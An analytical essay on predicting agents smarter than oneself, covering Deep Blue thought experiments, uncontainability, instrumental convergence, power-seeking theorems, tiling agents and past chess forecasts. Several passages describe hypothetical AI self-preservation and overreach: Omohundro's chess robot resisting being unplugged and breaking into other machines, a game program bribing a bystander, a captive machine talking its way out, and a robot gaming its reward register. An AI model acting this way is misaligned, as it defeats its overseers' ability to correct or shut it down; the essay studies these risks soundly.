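A thought experiment from Arbital shows how the unpredictability of a skilled player differs from that of a random one. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. Suppose your forecasts are well calibrated, so that Deep Blue plays a tenth of the moves to which you assign 10%, and so on. Even a weak player can achieve this. If there are 20 legal moves, you can assign 5% to each and be calibrated, because Deep Blue will play exactly one of them. If you know a little chess, you can do better by giving higher probabilities to moves that look sensible.

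A hypothetical second player, RandomBlue, draws each move at random from the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves. If you assign 10% to a move, RandomBlue has a 10% chance of playing it. In any position, your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

For example, suppose a move seems to give away the queen for nothing. You think there is a 10% chance that the sacrifice wins, through some sequence you can't see, and a 90% chance that it is a blunder. If Deep Blue always evaluates the sacrifice correctly and plays it exactly when it would win, you should assign a 10% probability to Deep Blue playing it. If Deep Blue then plays it, you can be sure that the sacrifice works. RandomBlue plays it 10% of the time whether or not it works, so when RandomBlue plays it, the chance that it works is still only 10%.

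Deep Blue need not be perfect for this to hold. Suppose it makes the sacrifice 95% of the time when the sacrifice works and 1% of the time when it doesn't. Your forecast of the move should then be:

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.104

Once Deep Blue has made the move, the chance that the sacrifice works is 0.095 / 0.104, or about 91%, by Bayes' theorem. RandomBlue would make the same move with the same 10.4% probability, but the chance that the sacrifice works would stay at 10%.

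More generally, Deep Blue plays a move z only if its estimate of the chance of winning, EU, is higher for z than for every other move. If you expected x and it plays z, you learn that EU[z] > EU[x]. Perhaps x was worse than you thought, but z also had to beat all the other moves, so you should mostly conclude that z is better than you thought. A surprising move from a stronger player is therefore evidence that the move is good, and you should expect the rest of the game to go worse for you. This doesn't apply to RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random. If you thought a move was unlikely because it looked bad, seeing RandomBlue play it gives you no reason to change your mind, so the surprise is evidence of a bad move.

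RandomBlue's mistakes also accumulate. Even if you give the real blunders a total probability of only 2% in each position, RandomBlue will blunder at least once in more than half of all 40-move games.

Identical forecasts of every move can still produce different forecasts of the game. Arbital's explanation is that people lack logical omniscience, the ability to work out everything that follows from what they know. The rules of chess already determine whether the queen sacrifice works, but you can't do the calculation, so Deep Blue's choice gives you part of the answer. If you could do all of Deep Blue's calculations, you would assign 100% probability to the move it was about to make, and RandomBlue would then play exactly like Deep Blue.

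Yudkowsky had developed this idea in a series of posts in 2008. In one of them, *Belief in Intelligence*, he asks what it means for a weak player to believe that Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". In any given position, the weak player would predict the same move for both. The belief affects only the predicted result, which is that Kasparov will win.

One reader was unimpressed, since nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another answered that the pinball is like RandomBlue in that you can work out the result from the chances of what happens at each step, which for the ball means bouncing left or right. But the chances of each of Kasparov's moves aren't enough to work out who will win, because you also need to know that he is trying to win.

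Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple heuristic, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The examples count against this, because a weak player expects to be equally surprised by the moves of Kasparov, Mr. G and a RandomBlue built from the same forecasts, though the three differ enormously in skill.

The rule about surprises also applies only if you know what you are facing. Suppose your opponent is equally likely to be Deep Blue or RandomBlue, and it sacrifices its queen. You assigned that move the same probability in both cases, so you can't tell from it which one you are facing. The chance that the sacrifice works is now about 51%, halfway between 91% and 10%. Similarly, a strange action by an AI suggests hidden skill only if you already have good reason to think the AI is skilled at the task; otherwise, the action may just be a fault.

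### Unpredictable without being smart

A system can be hard to predict without being more intelligent than the observer. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that an AI might search through options that people find hard to think about and still be less competent than people overall. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. People can also be hard to predict because they respond to one another. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a proof that, in games where players are unsure of their opponents' payoffs, even perfectly rational players are impossible to predict without further assumptions.

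Two results from the theory of computation often come up in this debate. Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial behaviour, meaning any behaviour that some programs show and others do not.

The proof uses a program that does the opposite of whatever is predicted about it. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever delete a file. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code. If the checker's answer is "never deletes a file", the program deletes one, and if the answer is "deletes a file", the program stops without deleting anything. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

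This result applies to minds of any strength, so a superintelligence could not build a perfect checker either, even for programs written by people. People can still analyse particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program consisting of one line of addition will never delete a file. Anyone with a copy of Deep Blue can also find out its next move by running it, because it has to move within a time limit.

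Rice's theorem rules out a safety test that gives the right verdict on every possible program. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite it to explain why nobody could always recognise in advance that a superintelligence meant to do harm, and they conclude that results of this type rule out 100% guarantees of security. That conclusion is too strong if it applies to every individual system, because developers could refuse to run any program without a proof that it is safe, though this would mean rejecting some safe programs that are too hard to analyse. The theorem does not settle whether a superintelligence could pass.

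The other idea is computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to find out what a process will do is to run it step by step. Some processes have a shortcut. If a coin starts with heads showing and someone turns it over every minute, we can tell that it will show heads after 100 minutes without imagining all 100 turns. The scientist Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many processes have no such shortcut. In the online edition, he observes that people who see complex behaviour quickly imagine some underlying freedom, because it seems implausible that a system following definite rules could be truly unpredictable.

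Irreducibility adds a time constraint to Vinge's principle. An irreducible process has no shortcut, so even a very intelligent observer must run a copy of it to predict its exact course, and the copy gives a forecast only if it runs faster than the original or starts earlier. But Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that people can predict some irreducible physical processes if they ignore the small-scale details.

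### Games that are too simple

Vinge's principle fails in games that people can already play perfectly. *Practice makes perfect*, an article in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, explains that chess is finite, has no element of chance and hides nothing from either player. In theory, two perfect players would therefore know 100 moves in advance how a game was going to end. Chess is unpredictable only because nobody can do the calculation. People can do it for noughts and crosses, so even a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategy.

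A person who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly may still be unable to predict a machine's first move, because all nine opening squares lead to a draw if neither side makes a mistake. But the principle that a weaker mind cannot predict a stronger one's moves applies only in domains where it is possible to play better than the observer.

Prediction also depends on the machine being able to act only within the game. Yudkowsky imagines a noughts-and-crosses program that uses its transistors as a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent in the face. A person who had worked out every possible game would not have foreseen the offer.

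### Options nobody has thought of

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. This depends on the observer and the domain. A beginner at chess can't imagine everything a top program might do on the board, but knows the program won't knock the board over. The critical question for Yudkowsky is whether an AI is uncontainable in the real world.

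In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that people don't know, so they would not recognise its strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. The article *strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the tenth century trying to guess how people in the twentieth would cool a house. They might suggest building it somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but they would not think of an air conditioner. Even with an exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect it to work unless someone explained how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

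Chess programs are evidence mainly for the weaker form, because chess players know the rules of the game. A player who doubts a queen sacrifice can often play through the next few moves and see why it wins. The observer of the air conditioner doesn't know some of the rules it works by.

An agent can't be strongly uncontainable in every domain, since noughts and crosses has no unknown rules to exploit. One reason to expect strong uncontainability in other domains is that people know little about some of them. Human psychology, for example, is very complicated, and past discoveries about how to manipulate people have often been surprising. Another is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the technology of the twentieth, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter.

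Some subjects, though, seem well understood. Chemists know enough about atoms to be confident that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, whoever designs it. The absence of any sign of alien civilisations is also weak evidence about what the most powerful agents can do. If faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be even harder to explain why nobody has arrived.

The historical argument shows that unknown facts can matter more than cleverness, but it is weaker evidence about what one very intelligent agent could do. The twentieth century had air conditioning because a great many people had spent centuries doing experiments. A genius in the tenth century would not have invented it by thinking harder. An AI would likewise have to run experiments, which takes time, or notice something in existing data that people have missed. Finding something new in existing data is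 more plausible for psychology than for chemistry, because people have written a vast amount about themselves and understand only part of it. Vinge's prediction that a captive machine would talk its way out relies on this kind of gap in people's understanding of themselves.

It is also unclear whether people could understand such a strategy afterwards. A person from the tenth century could learn why an air conditioner works, but a chimpanzee could not. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, stresses that human language is very limited and that this limits human thought. If some of a superintelligence's ideas lie beyond those limits, people might check every step of its plan by following rules on paper and still not understand why it works.

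## What can still be predicted about a more capable agent?

A weak chess player can't predict Deep Blue's next move but can be almost certain that it will win. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result.

### Predicting the result

The Elo formula turns a difference in strength into a forecast:

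expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the first player's rating minus the second's. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 91%, which could mean ten wins and one loss, or nine wins and two draws, in eleven games. A lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 99%. Matches are easier to predict than single games. If the games are independent and there are no draws, a player who trails by 400 points has a 9% chance of winning any one game but less than a 1% chance of winning at least three out of five.

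The forecast requires no knowledge of chess. It works because ratings summarise many past games, both sides start level, and both are trying to win. If a grandmaster rated 800 points above a child decides to lose, the formula still gives the grandmaster an expected score of 99%, but the child will win. The grandmaster's skill makes this more certain, since strong players are better at losing on purpose.

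Even if you know a more capable agent's goal, you can predict only the outcomes that the goal covers. You can be sure that Deep Blue will beat you at chess, but you can't predict which pieces you will have left. Outside chess, people would care about many things besides whether a superintelligence achieved its goal.

### Goals that serve other goals

It may be possible to predict some of an agent's intermediate goals without knowing its final goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves.

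Steve Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a 2008 lecture, argues from the example of a powerful robot that only wants to play chess. The robot can't play if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to resist. More computers would improve its play, which gives it a reason to break into other machines, and a better algorithm would improve every future game, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because if someone changed the goal, its future self would stop working towards chess. Omohundro expected it to behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Hardly any of this reasoning depends on the goal being chess, and Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) describes such drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

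*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) pairs instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can infer an agent's final goals from its intelligence. Instrumental convergence would restore some predictability, because agents with different final goals would still tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Bostrom's list of these includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

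Bostrom reasons that because these things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that this conclusion doesn't follow. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. Similarly, an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by improving its own mind first. This example also counts against Yampolskiy's suggestion that all instrumental goals reduce to becoming the most intelligent agent possible.

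### Do most goals favour power?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to settle the matter with mathematics. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. An optimal agent chooses its moves so as to collect as much reward as possible. The power of a state s is roughly how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

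power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current step's. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is ½, the average value of one random number. An agent that can move freely between two states can settle in the better one, so its power is ⅔, the average value of the larger of two random numbers. With nine such states, its power would be 0.9.

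Turner and colleagues then asked how often it is optimal to keep options open. They shuffled a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. For example, suppose an agent can shut down or stay forever in either of two rooms, and only its long-run reward matters. Three different rewards can go to these three states in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two. The other four make it optimal to stay on. With 1,000 rooms, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,001 shuffles. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

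These theorems apply to perfectly optimal agents in finite environments, and they count every shuffle equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some shuffles are more likely than others. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the use of state counts to predict an agent's behaviour. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a vast network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rooms do, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless. If it is wrong because any sensible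 agent would regard all of Dreamland as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to whether an agent would accept shutdown.

Gallow's approach avoids this problem by letting an agent care about anything, including how it reaches a result. For instance, an AI that wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize resources. Gallow assumes that the AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. The AI is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off choice. Gallow finds only three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later.

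The second and third biases come from the advantage of choosing later. Suppose the AI can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. Keeping its desires lets it pick the better of two futures instead of settling for a third. If each of the three futures is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep its desires two times out of three. Or suppose a game offers a different prize on each of five days and ends when the AI takes one. The first prize is its favourite only one time in five, so it will usually wait.

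But a bias towards future choices is not a bias towards survival. Suppose the AI can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette can lead to more choices, so the bias favours it. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains a little truth but is "mostly false".

Random desires are a strange model of a trained AI, as Gallow partly concedes. Developers want agents that can finish long jobs, and an agent can't finish a job if someone switches it off. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot assumes only a goal of this kind, so the objections to counting don't apply to it. But developers can also train an agent to accept being switched off, and neither Omohundro's argument nor the theorems show how well that training would work.

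In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one option lets the agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, practically any agent will choose it. Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, so which option an agent prefers can depend on its goals.

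For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should take the first position, because the second would leave a 1 in 12 chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance of success instead of 1 in 9. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

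The exception is a position from which an agent could bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Almost every agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) would seek such a position, unless reaching it required a very large sacrifice or the agent already expected to do very well. Instrumental convergence is therefore more useful for predicting the behaviour of a superintelligence with a good chance of overpowering everyone than that of one agent among many equals.

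An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. If everyone at a table will agree to whatever pizza anyone suggests, each person has complete power over the order. Agents with several goals may also limit how much power they seek. As Thorstad points out, many people want more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone who predicts that an AI would disempower humanity has to show that power would outweigh everything else it valued.

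Even the prediction that an agent will preserve its goals is disputed. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a desire for revenge and shows it to its rivals to deter attacks. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) also argues that some environments would give an AI reason to change its goals. Helena Ward and Jen Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* objects more generally that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to its goals, because it no longer has that goal. This may be right about what rationality requires, but it hardly affects the prediction for an agent that compares possible futures by its present goal. If that goal is to play chess, for example, a future in which the agent gave it up would still rank lower because it would contain less chess.

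*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) reasonably concludes that such critiques don't eliminate the safety concern but do "change the empirical burden". The instrumental convergence thesis gives good reason to test whether AI systems resist shutdown or gather resources, but it can't replace those tests.

### Physics, competition and values

A few predictions require no knowledge of an agent's goals. Vinge had described an opaque wall across the future, and Yampolskiy quotes a reply from the physicist Michael Nielsen. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world that AI dominates, since they could at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. For example, nothing that leaves Earth can reach the nearest star beyond the Sun in less than about 4.2 years, no matter who designs it. Limits like this are about as reliable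 as any forecast can be, but they leave open most of what people want to know.

In his comment *Singularity and Predictability*, Bostrom made the bolder prediction that a superintelligence would colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This prediction combines a physical limit with instrumental convergence, so it has the weaknesses of instrumental convergence. For example, an AI whose only goal is to deliver milk would have no reason to colonise other stars. But if there were many superintelligences, only one would have to want to expand for colonisation to begin.

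Bostrom also expected economics to predict some behaviour if several independent agents competed, though he suspected they might not compete. Omohundro explains how competition could make agents more predictable. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for each move to a city it prefers. A rival could sell it three moves and leave it where it started, $30 poorer. Agents that correct such inconsistencies avoid this loss. Competition would also tend to even out prices, since anyone who found the same computing power on sale at two prices could buy at the lower price and resell at the higher one.

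These forecasts concern the market as a whole and are little help in predicting any one agent's plans. They would also fail if a single agent became powerful enough to ignore its competitors, which is when people would most want a forecast.

Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion was that the world after the singularity would settle into one of a few states. People will create the first superintelligences, or may become them, so they should be able to influence what these minds value. Advanced technology would then let the minds reshape the world to fit their values. Each plausible set of values has a state of the world that best satisfies it, which Bostrom called an attractor. To predict the distant future, one would need to work out which values the most influential people will hold when the first superintelligence arrives.

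This forecast assumes that people can give a machine the values they intend. Bostrom's later work undermines that assumption, because if almost any goal can be combined with high intelligence, a design error could produce a superintelligence with values nobody holds. The range of possible end states would then be enormous. Even if the machine had the right values, people might correctly predict "as much happiness as possible" without being able to picture the resulting world, just as they might correctly predict that "Deep Blue will reach a winning position" without being able to picture the position.

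### Approving a successor

People can also base predictions on how an agent works. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they knew how it searched through possible moves, according to LessWrong's entry on Vingean uncertainty. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, quoted by Yampolskiy, argued more generally that people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design.

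A seed AI would depend on this kind of reasoning to judge whether a more capable successor will pursue the right goal, since it can't work out everything the successor will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who call this problem Vingean reflection. They argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, doesn't capture it. Such an agent compares options by calculating their consequences, which would include every action of its successor.

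The seed AI instead needs a general statement, such as "any action the successor chooses, in any situation, will be safe". Programmers already prove statements like this about simple software. They can show that a program will alphabetize any list of names without knowing which names it will receive.

Ideally, the successor could approve its own successor in the same way, and so on indefinitely. Researchers call such a series tiling agents, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a problem with the most obvious way to build one. Suppose a seed AI takes an action only after proving that it is safe, using a fixed set of axioms and rules called T. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same policy and also uses T. It might reason as follows:

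1. I don't know which actions the successor will take, but it will have a proof in T that each one is safe.
2. To approve the design, I need to show that each action really will be safe.
3. So I need to prove, using T, that whatever T proves to be safe is safe.

The third step fails because of a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", T can already prove P. The seed AI can therefore justify trusting T only for actions it could prove safe without that trust. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls this inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle.

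The proof of the theorem is short. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Logicians can construct a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then P is true". If T proved S, it could also prove that it had done so, and from these two facts it could derive P. This argument can be carried out within T, so T proves that if S is provable, P is provable. By the original assumption, T then proves that if S is provable, P is true. That is what S means, so T has proved S and can therefore derive P. The same argument works for any statement P. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would therefore prove every statement, including "deleting every file is safe" and "0 = 1".

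The seed AI could approve a successor with weaker axioms if T can prove that those axioms are reliable. But that successor could approve only one with still weaker axioms, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. In an intelligence explosion, later generations should be able to prove more.

The obstacle arises when a successor's safety depends on proofs that the successor has yet to find, and the seed AI has to justify trusting them. It doesn't arise when the seed AI can prove directly from the successor's code that the successor will never do some particular thing. The computer scientist Nada Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that systems which modify themselves should have to supply a proof with each modification. If people trust the program that checks the proofs, and that program never changes, the system doesn't have to justify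 trusting its own axioms. Even where the obstacle does arise, it doesn't show that the successor is dangerous. Mathematicians trust the axioms of arithmetic, although those axioms can't prove their own consistency.

Later work has solved part of the problem by giving up certainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements so that a reasoner comes to trust its own future judgements. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, for a reasoner with unlimited time to think, and it covers beliefs rather than choices of action. There is still no general method by which a limited agent could safely approve a smarter one.

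MIRI studied proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, while acknowledging that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on them. Some coding agents that edit their own programs instead choose between modifications using scores on programming tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between these scores and the agents' potential for further improvement, so the version that does best today may not lead to the best descendants. A test of ability also does not show what an agent will use that ability for.

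### When the goals are unknown or inconsistent

All these predictions, except those based on the limits of physics, depend on what the agent is trying to do, or at least on whether it pursues some goal consistently. Developers do not write a goal into today's neural networks, so inspecting a network's design reveals much less about its goal than inspecting Deep Blue's design did.

Good behaviour in training is not enough to identify an agent's goal. Thorstad describes an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. The agent also came to value the keys themselves, and in an environment with plenty of them it collected keys and ignored the chests. Anyone who assumed it only wanted to open chests would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. Thorstad replies that a model trained on text from nearly every field is much less likely to make this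 mistake. Such a model could still make subtler ones.

Omohundro's chess robot could have a similar hidden error. If it counts its wins in an internal register, a robot whose goal is to win and one whose goal is a high number in the register will both play excellent chess, as long as playing is the only way to raise the number. If they become able to edit the register, the first will keep playing and the second will stop. We could not have told them apart from their earlier games, however many they had played.

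An agent might also have no consistent goal. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove its own inconsistencies, because each could make it waste resources. Tarsney assumes in his proofs that agents maximise expected utility, but he is sceptical of arguments that optimisation would force them to do so. An agent with circular preferences loses money only if someone offers it the right series of trades and it keeps accepting them.

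Even if an agent did become consistent, an observer might not know in advance which goal it would end up with. The agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can become consistent by reversing any one of these preferences. Its favourite city will then be Memphis, New York or Chicago, depending on which preference it reverses.

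## How wrong were forecasts of when machines would win at chess and Go?

Chess and Go are a simpler test of human foresight than a future AI would be, because everyone knows the program's goal and anyone can check who won. People spent decades forecasting when machines would beat the best players. This happened in chess in 1997, when Deep Blue won a match against Garry Kasparov, and in Go in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players.

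The most famous chess forecast predicted a machine victory far too early, several later ones predicted it much too late, and nearly all the best-known Go forecasts were also too late. These errors don't by themselves support Vinge's principle, because the forecasters were predicting how fast human programmers would make progress, not what a smarter agent would do. They are better evidence on whether people would foresee the arrival of a powerful AI.

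### The ten-year forecast

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in a 1957 talk that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that in the same period a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements". A journal printed the talk early the next year, and the economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces the four predictions.

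Chess programs barely existed at the time. Programmers could not make a machine follow the rules of chess until 1958, according to *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), written by the builders of Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue. MacHack-6, the first program to play as well as an average tournament player, appeared about eight years later, just before Simon and Newell's deadline. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years after the talk, so the forecast was thirty years too early.

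In a 1998 email exchange, Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). This is a fair defence of his claim that a computer could win at chess, but he also predicted when it would happen, and it took four times as long as he had said.

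Other people at the time were more cautious. *Chess and Computers*, by the chess historian Winter, reprints a report of a 1963 Moscow television debate in which three Soviet grandmasters discussed whether the world champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Yuri Averbakh thought scientists could build a machine able to compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years. Vasily Smyslov, a former world champion, said a machine could no more outplay a man than a mechanical composer could rival human imagination. David Bronstein guessed that people and machines would have separate championships by 2000. Averbakh's date was about ten years too late, since Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in 1988. Bronstein was right, because computers have had their own world championship since 1974 and still can't compete for the human title.

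In the same year, two American writers predicted that people would probably keep the chess title "for centuries to come". They made an exception for "a fantastic superspeed electronic brain", which reasonably describes the machines that eventually won. Bobby Fischer, the future world champion, told a reader of *Boys' Life* in 1968 that a computer could eventually become champion, since this couldn't be as hard as putting a man on the Moon. He hoped it wouldn't happen in his lifetime, but it happened before he died in 2008.

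### Levy's bet

The best-documented forecast from this period is a bet. In August 1968, the AI researcher John McCarthy lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, at a party in Edinburgh. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), McCarthy remarked that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, also an AI researcher, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

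Levy was then earning £895 a year. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he says he was certain of winning because he had just easily beaten a leading program, and he thought McCarthy was an expert carried away by his own science. Two more computer scientists later joined McCarthy's side and Michie doubled his stake, which brought the total to £1,250.

Levy saw no point in a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In 1978 he played a six-game match in Toronto against Chess 4.7, running on a mainframe. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, then won the next two. He chose a risky opening in the fourth and lost. He won the fifth, which made the score 3½–1½, and they did not play the sixth. His strategy was to make moves whose purpose lay further ahead than the program could search.

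Levy won a second bet, of $1,000 over five years, by beating Cray Blitz, the reigning computer champion. In 1989 Deep Thought beat him 4–0, the score he had predicted. It had taken 21 years for a program to beat him, rather than the ten McCarthy had bet on.

Levy was right about his own matches, but his long-range forecasts were less reliable. In about 1973 he doubted that any program would become an International Master before the end of the century, and wrote that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* pairs this remark with a 1979 magazine interview, by which time he had changed his mind. By 1990 Deep Thought had scored 86% in 14 games against International Masters.

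### Experts who expected it never to happen

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He gave no date, but he was wrong about the kind of program that would win, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

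Many of the optimists had also assumed that chess requires general intelligence. In a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a history of the field which says that its young founders believed anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. This false premise could lead to a forecast that was too early or too late, depending on whether the forecaster thought general intelligence was close or remote.

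McCarthy noticed the problem when he paid Levy in 1978. He wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him. He was sorry that the real progress had come from "brute force" programs, which examined enormous numbers of positions in a fairly simple way.

A panel at a 1984 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) was still divided on whether a computer would *ever* beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Deep Blue did so thirteen years later.

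Kasparov was the most confident of the doubters. When asked at a press conference in January 1988 whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way". Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. In a 1989 interview, translated by Winter, Kasparov said "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" and argued that no program would surpass human intuition and imagination. By 1990 he had conceded to Deep Thought's builders that a machine searching a billion positions a second might defeat most grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!"

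In February 1996 Garry Kasparov lost a game to Deep Blue but won the match 4–2. In May 1997 he lost the rematch 3½–2½. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in the rematch, a fifth of the speed he had said he could withstand.

### Extending the ratings

Forecasters could also predict when a machine would win without working out what chess requires. Programs had been playing rated opponents since the 1960s, so forecasters could plot the programs' ratings against time and extend the line to the world champion's rating.

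In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986), Levy extrapolated from the ratings that programs had achieved between 1967 and 1985, and the line reached the champion's level in 1994, three years too early. This result is reported in a newsgroup discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), which takes it from a later book that Levy co-wrote. Writing in HuffPost in 2016, in *The Games Computers Play*, Levy remembered having predicted 1997 in the 1986 article, which would have been exactly right. He may have given one year for reaching the champion's rating and another for winning a match, but the forecast was good in either case.

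Three years after drawing the graph, Levy was much less accurate. At the 1989 computer championship in Edmonton, he and 42 other computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program would become the best chess player. Levy answered 2014. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building Deep Thought, answered 1994, and one person answered "never". Among those who gave a year, the average was 2005. The median was about 2000, which was three years too late and as accurate as the graph. The individual answers varied too widely for any one of them to be reliable.

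The programmer Robert Hyatt had answered 2000. By 1993 he had moved his guess to the decade from 2010 to 2020, because he had spent years failing to get his program to judge isolated passed pawns correctly. These pawns have no friendly pawns beside them and no enemy pawns in their way, and they can win or lose a game. Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program couldn't search far enough ahead to find out. He concluded that programs would need much better chess knowledge to beat players like Kasparov. Hyatt knew the weaknesses of chess programs as well as anyone, and this made his forecast worse, because a program can misjudge some positions and still win a match if it calculates well enough in the others.

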